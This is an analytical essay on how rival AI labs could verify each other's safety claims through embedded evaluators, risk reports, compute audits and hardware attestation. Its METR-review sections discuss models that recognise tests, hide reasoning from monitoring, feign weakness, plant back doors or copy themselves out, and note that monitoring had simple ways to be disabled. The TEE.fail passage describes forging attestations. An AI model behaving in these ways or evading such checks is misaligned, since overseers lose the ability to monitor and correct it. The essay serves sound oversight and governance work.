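Amodei's comparison with banking fits the working arrangement, since large banks do have government examiners who work on their premises, follow decisions over months and get to know the staff. But their powers are quite different from those of evaluators inside an AI company. In the United States, an examiner has a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't remove the examiner for asking unwelcome questions. The agencies behind the examiners can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it, and remove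 executives. Gyges says they will send bank employees to prison, which slightly overstates their power. They can refer suspected crimes, but imprisonment requires a prosecutor and a court.

METR cannot make Anthropic run a test or delay a release. If it found that Anthropic had skipped a promised test, its main remedy would be to publish that finding, with any redactions the company required.

METR's role is in one respect more useful to a rival than a bank supervisor's, because supervisors usually keep their detailed findings confidential. Competing banks don't see the evidence or, in most cases, even the conclusion. They can tolerate this because the same authorities examine all of them and can force a reckless bank to change. An embedded evaluator without those powers has to persuade rivals, so publication matters far more and each redaction does more damage.

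Evaluators who have legal powers may not use them. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's 2023 collapse found that the Fed's supervisors had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. An evaluator who works inside a lab for years could become similarly slow to demand fixes. Banking regulators often rotate their examiners to prevent this, and a pool of evaluation organisations could rotate across labs for the same reason.

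Amodei wants governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's commitment. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. To answer Gyges, the proposal would have to include a right of access that the company can't withdraw. To satisfy a rival, it would also have to require that someone other than the company decide which redactions are justified.

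## What does a published safety case or risk report prove?

Most rivals will never meet an embedded evaluator, so they will judge a lab largely by what it publishes about itself. The most detailed of these publications are safety cases and risk reports. A safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A risk report is a lab's own assessment of its safeguards and the dangers its models pose. The two overlap, but a lab is freer to conclude in a risk report that it doesn't know.

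### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases became standard in Britain's offshore oil industry after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Operators had to argue in writing that their own installation was safe. Before that, they had mostly followed a list of rules.

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions the argument depends on. For example, a lab that wants to release a model that can give dangerous answers about biology might claim that the release won't noticeably raise the chance that a novice makes a biological weapon. It could argue that a novice would need many such answers, and that the lab would block most of the requests and ban the account before the novice had enough.

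| Part | What the lab writes | Could an outside reader check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | The filter blocked 99.5% of 10,000 dangerous requests | Partly, by sending other requests |
| Evidence | Experts attacked the filter for 500 hours and found no reliable way past it | Only by finding a way past it |
| Evidence | Staff ban abusive accounts within an hour | No |
| Assumption | A novice needs dozens of answers, not one or two | Yes, with a biologist's help |
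| Assumption | Nobody can use the model without the filter | No |
| Assumption | Nobody steals the model's weights | No |

A rival can also check the argument itself without any access to the lab. If a filter blocks 99.5% of requests, someone who tries 200 times still has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer, so the claim depends on the lab banning users quickly and on the novice needing many answers. But the rival would have to take most of the facts on trust, including that nobody uses the model without the filter. That assumption can easily fail without customers noticing, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* illustrates.

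Real cases are much longer. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the section on misaligned models has eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims, and a list of limitations. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe misalignment that runs through its behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this with four weaker statements. It considers such a flaw unlikely given its experience with earlier models, and also unlikely given its alignment tests. It considers the flaw only "somewhat unlikely" given its experience with deliberately adversarial training, and also only "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained these models.

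Four weak pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a hidden flaw, and each piece of evidence is three times as likely if the model is sound as if it is flawed. One piece lowers the chance of a flaw to 25%, and four independent pieces lower it to about 1%. But a model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could make several pieces misleading at once, and then all four together might be little stronger than one. A rival lab could repeat the adversarial training on its own models, but it couldn't check how Anthropic trained these models.

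### Why silence doesn't expose a careless lab

There is an economic argument that labs shouldn't need much checking, because a careful lab will publish its evidence and everyone can assume the worst of any lab that doesn't. Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, 1981) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*, 1981) developed this argument for sellers who know more than buyers about their products.

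Suppose every lab has a safety score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely. A lab can publish its score at no cost or say nothing, but it can't lie. If every lab kept quiet, rivals would assume a score of 50, so any lab above 50 would do better to publish. Rivals would then assume that a silent lab scored about 25, and the labs above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the very worst labs are silent, so rivals can infer that a silent lab's score is near 0.

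The argument requires rivals to know that every lab has a score. The accounting theorist Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). Suppose that 25 labs out of 100 have no score because they have no evidence. In equilibrium, the 25 labs with scores below 33 also stay silent. Rivals correctly assume that a silent lab would score 33 on average, but half of the silent labs are concealing bad results, and rivals cannot tell which.

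In Dye's model, a lab with nothing to publish has done nothing wrong. But a real lab may have no evidence because it never ran the test, which is itself a way of cutting corners. If rivals give some benefit of the doubt to labs that publish nothing, a lab that expects bad results may do best not to run the test.

A lab also chooses which results to include. Suppose a careful lab passes each safety test 95% of the time and a careless lab passes half the time. A lab publishes eight passes, and its rivals were initially 50% confident that it was careful. If they know it ran only eight tests, they should now be 99% confident, because a careless lab would pass all eight only once in 256 attempts. But the lab could publish the same pages after running 20 tests and selecting eight passes. Even a careless lab would get at least eight passes 87% of the time, so rivals who knew the results were selected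 this way should be only about 54% confident.

Publishing can also reveal secrets. If those secrets were worth 10 points, labs with scores below 20 would stay silent even if everyone knew that they had scores. Disclosure laws can require a lab to publish something, but the lab still chooses most of the words.

The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, welcomed Anthropic's 186-page August report, which contained a good deal of alarming news that the company didn't have to disclose. He thought somewhat better of Anthropic as a result, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", but a hostile rival wouldn't presume that.

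### What METR found in the full versions

A reviewer who has read the unredacted text can say whether the lab left out the most damaging information. METR first did this for Anthropic in October 2025, when it reviewed the company's pilot report on sabotage. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a misaligned model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued in the report that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

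For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the evaluators read the full report, a critique by an internal stress-testing team, samples of data from alignment tests, and the evidence Anthropic used to conclude that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds. They interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report or the documents behind it. They also had Anthropic confirm a checklist of assumptions their judgement depended on, but they couldn't publish the answers.

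METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low and with its assessment of each of nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model planting a back door in code or copying itself out of the company. It was less convinced by Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks. METR thought the model could in theory do a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so Anthropic might be too confident in its monitoring. METR also disputed the claim that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since this could mislead researchers while the model waited for a better opportunity.

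Anthropic revised the report in response to METR's criticism. A draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final version listed nine minor and three significant ones, some of them new. This is good evidence that Anthropic took criticism of its document seriously, but weaker evidence about the safeguards, because a lab can fix an unclear paragraph without changing how it trains or monitors a model.

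METR had a similar arrangement for Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and Anthropic gave it the unredacted text. METR found the evidence in the March version generally clear but wanted more analysis in places (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026).

They were much more critical in the May review that faulted Anthropic's staff survey. It covered the part of the February risk report about AI that automates research. METR (2026), an updated version of that review, lists the private material the evaluators used, including an internal critique and some results of monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own later tests and the lack of public reports of the model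 automating a key field of research.

So Anthropic had reached what METR considered the right answer without adequate evidence. That might satisfy a rival who cares only about the danger from that model, but it should worry one who wants to know whether the lab works carefully, since the same method could give a wrong answer next time.

The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues is less informative. The reviewers had only the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was coherent but could not check it against other records.

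### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the May review, METR had also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do the research unaided. By August, it was an open question whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for such acceleration in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's main set of safety commitments. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic crosses the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra computing power or other inputs.

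In the public version of the August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under two, according to Brinsa, who quotes both versions. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which read both versions, used the private figures to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

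The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it determines which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. The public sentence matched the company's best estimate but left out the uncertainty, which was the most useful part when the estimate was so close to the threshold. If Anthropic thought there was, say, a 35% chance that it had already passed a factor of two, a flat "not yet" gave readers the wrong idea of how sure it was.

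Under Milgrom's theory, readers of a vague statement should assume the least favourable thing the writer could truthfully mean. A reader who did this would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.99 and been nearly right, but would still have believed the "not yet".

To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the private text and let the comparison appear in METR's review, although it had the right to redact it. A lab determined to mislead people would presumably have used that right. But the correction took almost three months. METR published it on 5 November, after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and six companies had signed the White House accord. According to Cotra, Anthropic told prospective investors that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra had not seen the redacted evidence, but she concluded from METR's wider assessment of the company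 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

Labs can also change a threshold, but publication lets rivals see the change. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had rewritten two of its thresholds since its previous risk report. One, on novel weapons, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who want to do harm and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledged that its models may give such people significant help but said that they don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the new wording, but because both versions are public, rivals can ask why it changed.

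### What a full report would give away

Anthropic (2025) said it redacted passages of the pilot report that would make misuse easier or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. METR considered the redactions justified on balance. They covered details of how Anthropic filters its training data, how it trains its models and how one generation differs from the next, and METR agreed that competitors could plausibly use these details.

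Attackers would be more interested in a safeguard's weak points. In the August 2026 report, Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring didn't cover all of its AI agents' work and that there were simple ways to disable it. It described the specific weaknesses only in the private version, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The concern about training data is specific to AI, because a future model could learn from a public report how the monitoring of earlier models failed.

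Evidence about effort is often less sensitive. A competitor would gain little from knowing when a test was run, how long the testers had, who approved the release, or whether anyone objected. Some of this might be embarrassing, but embarrassment isn't one of Anthropic's two reasons for redaction.

| | Everything published | Redacted text published, with a reviewer who has read the rest | Full text for auditors or regulators only |
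| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What a rival can check | The argument and the evidence cited | The argument and part of the evidence | Nothing directly |
| Whom the rival must trust | The lab, not to have left anything out | The lab and the reviewer | The auditor or regulator |
| What competitors and attackers learn | A great deal | A little | Almost nothing, unless someone leaks it |
| Likely failure | Staff stop writing down their doubts | The public wording is more confident than the private wording | Nobody else can catch a mistake |

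Full publication may not serve rivals best, because it could make staff less candid. Anthropic's private report was useful to METR because someone had written in it that the company might be over the line. If every internal draft became public, the next author might leave out such a concern, and then no reviewer could find it.

Confidential access protects secrets better, and it may be the only acceptable choice for the details of a security flaw. But it would hide a lab's argument about its frontier models from other labs, which employ many of the people best able to find errors in it. Confidential review also happens only if somebody asks for it. The Next Web reports that a trust with power over Anthropic can demand an outside review of the risk reports but had not done so. The Next Web also wanted outsiders to examine an incident that Anthropic had redacted from the August report. Mowshowitz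 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted redactions as a condition of METR's access to the company, but suggested that Congress subpoena the whole assessment.

For competing labs, a redacted report with a well-informed reviewer seems the best compromise, provided that the reviewer checks more than the deletions. Anthropic marks many deletions clearly. For instance, the table of contents in its February 2026 report lists an entire appendix as redacted. In 2025, Anthropic asked METR to comment on the scope of the redactions, the reasons for them, whether they struck a fair balance, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. The August episode suggests that reviewers could also be asked whether someone who had read only the public version would reach the same conclusion with the same confidence.

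### When a safety case becomes paperwork

Even a complete and honest document proves little if nobody used it to make decisions. On 2 September 2006, for example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the fleet that was supposed to identify such dangers.

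In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case became a paperwork exercise. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, and had not told its customer how much was unfinished. QinetiQ, hired as independent adviser, supported the work without properly reading BAE's reports.

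The engineer Nancy Leveson raised a more general objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to start by trying to show that the system is unsafe.

Anthropic's 2025 pilot, like the Nimrod safety case, came too late to affect the release. Opus 4 had been on sale since May, and METR's review appeared in October. The company's August 2026 report includes a section on reviews before a model's internal deployment, when a bad finding could still stop the deployment. Unlike QinetiQ, METR clearly read what it was reviewing. METR and Anthropic's own stress-testing team also both looked for flaws in the pilot report, so Anthropic has done better on Leveson's objection.

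Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to discourage people from assuming that the system is safe. He also wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written by people who know the system instead of outside consultants. A 186-page report is probably too long by that standard, although frontier models may need more explanation because they are less well understood than a 30-year-old aircraft.

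Defenders of safety cases can also point out that BAE's record of unresolved hazards let Haddon-Cave establish after the crash who had left the work unfinished and who had failed to ask about it. A lab that publishes a detailed case takes a similar risk, since an employee, a reviewer or an investigator may later show that a specific statement in it was false. A careless lab has more to fear from this than a careful one, but only if someone is likely to check the case.

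## Can staffing and compute figures show that safety work got its share?

A rival might ask for staffing and compute figures instead of reading a 186-page argument. Safety work takes staff, money and compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) that a lab could have used for something else, so giving it a large share looks like a sign of care. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes Anthropic as calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But the best-known promise of resources for safety work was so vague that people still can't say exactly what the lab had committed to.

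### The 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this problem over those four years.

The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining 25 or so members. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said the team never got close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike wrote publicly that the team had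 sometimes been "struggling for compute".

How much was the team supposed to get? Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units, about what it would use in the following year, and that its use then doubled annually to 200, 400 and 800. The pledge could mean several things:

| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of compute in year 1 | Share in year 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
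| 20 units, spread evenly | 20 | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20 units, mostly at the end (1, 1, 1, then 17) | 20 | 1% | 2.1% |
| A fifth of the chips OpenAI already had, running for all four years | 80 | 20% | 2.5% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses | 300 | 20% | 20% |

The most generous reading of the promise is worth 15 times as much as the least generous. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% a year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it in the fourth year. Outsiders were no better informed. The South China Morning Post described the promise as a fifth of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could easily include chips it had not yet bought.

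The wording of a pledge matters more when compute grows faster. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute is about tripling each year. If its compute use also tripled each year, from 100 units in the first year to 2,700 in the fourth, a pledge spread evenly over those years would shrink to under 0.2% of the fourth year's total.

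The vagueness also weakens the case against OpenAI. If the company owed 5 units a year, it owed about 4 by the time the team closed, so the team could have received far less than 20% without OpenAI breaking its promise. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected "many teams to contribute". The refused requests make it hard to believe that the company was on track to keep its promise, but nobody outside could prove that it wasn't.

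In August 2024, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI was committed, as it had said in July 2023, to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This differed from the 2023 pledge. Altman left out the words "secured to date", which made the promise larger, but he also counted every kind of safety work, including work on products such as ChatGPT that the 2023 announcement had described as separate from the new team's.

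### What the labs disclose now

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July went to safety research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). For AI-driven research alone, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because they exclude work that improves both safety and capability. They also exclude compute for safety classifiers, the programs that screen for misuse.

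In August, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported a figure for the company's new monitoring that is about three times Anthropic's. This doesn't show that OpenAI was trying three times as hard, because its figure covers monitoring and Anthropic's covers research, and a lab could do a lot of one and very little of the other. The size of an overhead also depends on what it is added to. If monitoring adds 20% to the compute used to run AI agents, and those agents use a tenth of the company's compute, it adds only 2% to the total.

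Anthropic's figure covers a single week, which may not have been typical. If its safety teams used the same amount of compute every week and a big training run tripled all other use, the safety share would drop from 6% to about 2%, even though the lab had cut no safety work. A careless lab could make its safety share look larger by reporting a week between training runs.

Percentages can also hide large changes in the amounts. By You's estimate, Anthropic's spending on computing reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of the quarterly total went to research and development, which is only a guess, 6% of that half would be about $300 million. A lab whose budget grows this fast can give safety researchers far more compute each year while their share falls.

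Staffing figures are harder to find, and the best-known ones are from 2024. Fortune (2024) named eight researchers who had left OpenAI, including cofounder John Schulman. It also reported an estimate from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned that April, that about 16 remained of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of highly advanced AI. His estimate is useful, but it is a former employee's recollection from more than two years ago and a poor substitute for payroll records.

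Anthropic's September figures give a sense of how much human attention its monitoring gets. Each week its systems flag around 100,000 transcripts of agents' completed work for a closer look, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. That may be plenty if the automated checks rank the transcripts well. A rival would need to know how often the rest contain something a person would have acted on.

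Even with a trustworthy percentage, a rival wouldn't know where the safety compute came from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that can take extra safety compute either from its customers or from its capability research. In the model, taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time to learn, but taking it from customers causes no delay.

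In this model, when full-speed development would bring a 75% chance of catastrophe, doing extra safety work with compute taken from customers lowers it to 51%. That is within a percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research. Gan's regulator doesn't allow long delays, so this doesn't contradict the earlier finding that a common limit on research could do much more. The safety work also has to come early, so a pledge that lets a lab save most of the compute for the fourth year would be worth much less than one that doesn't.

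### What counts as safety work?

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI cited reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of how it aligned its models. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. The same method helped turn language models into products that millions of people wanted to use, so a lab could reasonably call it either safety work or product development.

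Suppose a lab uses 6% of its compute on work that serves only safety, 20% on work that serves both purposes, and 74% on capability alone. It could honestly report a safety share of 6% or 26%. Two labs that did the same work could therefore publish very different numbers, and the one with the stricter definition of safety work would look worse.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes counting any work that makes models more capable as capability work, even if it also makes them safer. This strict rule stops a lab from hiding capability research under a safety label, so it suits a rival worried about how fast the lab is advancing. A rival worried about whether the lab is being careful might prefer a separate category for mixed work, because otherwise a lab gets no credit for making its models safer by making them better at following instructions.

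Labs can also change people's job titles without changing their work. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) cites Leike as saying that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined the new Superalignment team. There was nothing improper about the move, which OpenAI disclosed in its announcement, but someone who counted Superalignment's members as new safety staff would have counted many of them twice. When the team closed, a count of its members would have fallen from 25 to zero, although some of them may have continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

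Some people also matter much more than their share of the headcount. Although losing Sutskever would have reduced the team's headcount by only 4%, Kahn's sources said he was the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for the team's compute.

Headcounts may soon become an even worse measure of safety work, because AI systems are doing more of it. Claude led about 26% of the research and development that Anthropic measured in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. A safety team of 50 people with thousands of agents may get more done than a team of 200 without them, so it would make sense to report staff and compute together.

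Counting chips can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a lab has 80 new chips and 20 old ones, and each new chip does ten times as much work as an old one. If the safety team gets all the old chips, it has 20% of the chips but only about 2% of the computing power.

### What a lab could sign

A lab could avoid most of these problems with a better attestation, a formal statement that a responsible person signs. OpenAI's pledge might have been worth more if it had read something like this:

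> In each of the four years from July 2023, we will use at least 5% of all the computing power we own or rent for research into controlling AI systems smarter than people. We will adjust for differences between chips. We will not count work on current products or work that also makes our models more capable. Our chief financial officer will sign the annual figure, and an outside auditor with access to our job records will publish an opinion on it.

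This is a smaller promise than many people thought OpenAI had made, but a rival could tell whether the company had kept it. It defines which work counts. It is measured as a share of everything the company uses, so it grows with the company. It covers a year, which is long enough that one unusual week makes little difference and short enough that the lab can't put everything off until the end. A named person is accountable if the figure is false, and someone outside the company is responsible for checking it.

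The signature matters only if the signatory could be penalized for a false statement. Dean and Larsen suggest labs start by including their compute figures in the safety frameworks they have to publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic spends on compute roughly every 13 minutes. So they want labs to move the figures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, or that employees might mislead them. But a chief executive who could be liable for a number has a good reason to make sure it's right.

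It would also be useful for a lab to publish how many compute requests its safety teams made and how many it refused, which was an issue in the Superalignment dispute. A lab could distort these figures by discouraging staff from asking. Even so, they would have given outsiders a better picture of OpenAI in early 2024 than the 20% compute pledge did.

### Checking the numbers

An auditor could begin by comparing the lab's total computing capacity with its recorded use. Suppose purchase records and cloud contracts show that a lab has 100,000 chips, which could provide 72 million chip-hours over 30 days. If the job logs account for 66 million, and the chips were idle for another 4 million, then 2 million are unaccounted for. That is under 3% of the total, but it's enough to run almost 2,800 chips around the clock for the month. The lab may keep untidy records, or it may have a project it hasn't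 disclosed.

A lab would have to falsify several kinds of records to fool an auditor who compares the logs with the total. Electricity use should match the time the chips were busy, and cloud providers keep their own billing records. The comparison fails if the auditor doesn't know about some of the chips, for example because a partner company rents them. Dean and Larsen count outside compute among the loopholes they worry about most.

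Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, the company logs who ran each research job, on which chips and when, along with the code and data. AI systems and people then classify the work. Every two weeks or so, the company publishes the totals, the discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and an estimated error rate. It also describes perhaps 30 projects not classified as capability research, which it picks at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. A company that had relabelled a big capability project as safety work would therefore be quite likely to have to describe it in public.

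Dean and Larsen think that a determined cheat could defeat the basic version of their scheme, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under heavy pressure. That is accurate enough to verify a slowdown, which is what they designed the scheme to do. In their example, capability work takes 66% of a lab's compute without a slowdown and 20% with one. But research that doesn't advance capabilities gets only 4% of the compute without a slowdown. If the error is six percentage points of total compute, a lab could report 4% and have done no such research.

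Staff figures are easier to test. Suppose a lab lists 200 people as safety staff, but 40 of them work on products. If an auditor picked 30 of those names at random from the payroll and checked each person's code and calendar for the last month, the chance of missing all 40 would be less than 1%. The sample would give only a rough estimate of how many people were mislabeled. If six of the 30 turned out to be working on products, the true share might be from about 10% to 35%. But learning that the list is unreliable may be enough for a rival.

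Interviews can reveal things that don't appear in any record, such as a manager telling a team to stop asking for chips, but only if employees feel free to speak. Kahn's sources insisted on anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the clause and would change it. An auditor would want to see a lab's exit agreements before relying heavily on what its staff said.

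### Proof without opening the files

All of this requires the lab to show someone its job logs, which contain much of what competitors would most like to know. Researchers have been working on ways to prove facts about computing without revealing anything else.

Confidential computing is the most developed. It relies on chips that can run a program in a sealed area whose contents even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. An outsider can check what is running there through a process called remote attestation:

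1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The lab and the rival agree on a program. It might read the lab's job logs, sort the jobs by a set of rules and output one number, the share that went to safety.
3. The chip loads the program and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
4. The rival sends a random number, so that the lab can't reuse an old reply.
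5. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number with its secret key. The rival checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, and the fingerprint against the agreed program.

The rival then knows which program produced the number without having seen the logs, but not whether the logs were complete, because a correctly working program will still add up false entries. Someone still has to check the logs against the chips.

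Another problem is who owns the hardware. Cloud companies sell confidential computing to customers who want to keep their data from the cloud company, and those customers usually assume that nobody will take the servers apart. A rival can't safely assume this, because the lab controls the building. In 2025, researchers described an attack called TEE.fail, in which someone with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment extracts a signing key from a protected server. With such keys, the researchers could run AI work on Nvidia chips without the promised protections and forge attestations that the protections were in place. Cameras, seals or surprise inspections could make this harder, but the rival would then be relying on people again.

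Workload classification reveals less about a lab's work, because it uses only outward signs such as how many chips a job occupies, how long it runs, how much power it draws and how much data the chips exchange. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks. When a lab serves customers, demand rises and falls during the day and the chips work in smaller groups. A cloud provider could probably tell these apart without reading any code. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as it would for customers. And no outward sign distinguishes safety research from capability research. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests and training it to write better code involve the same kinds of calculation on the same chips.

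A rival may also want proof that a particular training run produced a particular model, for instance to be sure that the lab tested the model it released and didn't train it further in secret. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a method. In outline, the lab saves copies of the model during training, records the data and settings it used between copies, and commits to these records by handing over their hashes. Later, a checker repeats the training for some randomly chosen intervals and sees whether each result is close to the next saved copy. The match won't be exact, because large computations on AI chips are not perfectly repeatable. The checker then compares the last copy with the model on sale.

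Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 intervals and the lab has falsified 50 of them. A checker who repeats 60 at random has about a 95% chance of catching at least one, using roughly 6% of the compute of the original training. If the lab has falsified only one, the chance is 6%. The checker can also repeat only the runs that the lab declares. To find undeclared runs, Shavit (2023) suggested in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* that chips should occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they are working on. An inspector could then pick chips at random, and the lab would have to match each fingerprint to a run it had declared.

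The checker in this scheme sees the model and some of its training data, so the lab has to trust the checker. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that requirement, because they let a lab prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data or the model. They are currently far too slow. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for a network with ten million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and train for many steps.

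### What is ready

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried part of this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute wants to test models without giving its questions to developers, who could train on them, and developers want the tests done without handing over their models. In the pilot, the partners ran the model on the questions inside a sealed area on Nvidia chips, and only the agreed results came out. They used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Claude, and public biology questions in place of secret ones.

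The pilot showed that the method works with willing partners. It didn't show that the method would withstand an attack by one of them, and by using a model as small as GPT-2, it avoided the difficulty of spreading a job across many chips. The pilot also tested a model rather than a company's accounts, but the same arrangement should work for adding up a job log, which takes much less computing than running a language model. That seems a sensible thing for two labs to try next.

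Two long reports assess the technology as a whole, mainly with agreements between countries in mind. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, but more access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for them. They add that the same approaches could help regulate companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is fairly optimistic that states could verify many kinds of agreement without speculative advances in technology, although they would have to invest in building and securing the equipment.

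| Method | What it could show a rival | State of the method in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll samples, interviews and job logs | Whether the reported share is roughly honest | Usable now, if the lab grants access |
| Comparing chips with recorded jobs | That there is no large hidden project on known chips | Usable now, but weak on chips rented through others |
| Confidential computing | That an agreed program produced the figure | On sale, but open to attack by whoever holds the machine |
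| Repeating parts of a training run | That a declared run produced a given model | Research stage |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The same, without revealing the model or data | Small networks only |

For the next year or so, commercial rivals would mostly have to rely on an auditor reading logs rather than on cryptography. Such an audit would have been enough to settle most of the argument about OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI budgeted compute every quarter, so an auditor could have found out in an afternoon how much the team had received.

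Leike also wrote in the same posts that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Perfect records could have shown which chips ran the team's jobs and for how long, but not whether the experiments were any good or whether anyone delayed a product because of what the team found.

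## Which costly actions set a careful lab apart?

Rivals can see that a product is late without reading job logs, and they know the delay cost the lab money. If a careless lab would not have accepted that loss, the delay is evidence of care. Economists call such an action a costly signal. It conveys intent because an insincere sender would not find it worth taking. Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his model, a degree can persuade an employer that someone is able even if the course taught them nothing, because less able people find a degree harder to get.

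### What a careless lab would pay

Suppose a lab gains 100 if its rivals trust it. Delaying a release costs a careful lab 60, because it would have used the time for tests anyway. The same delay costs a careless lab 150, because it had no tests planned and loses the sales. By delaying, the careful lab gains 40 overall and the careless lab would lose 50, so only the careful lab delays, and its rivals can tell that it is careful.

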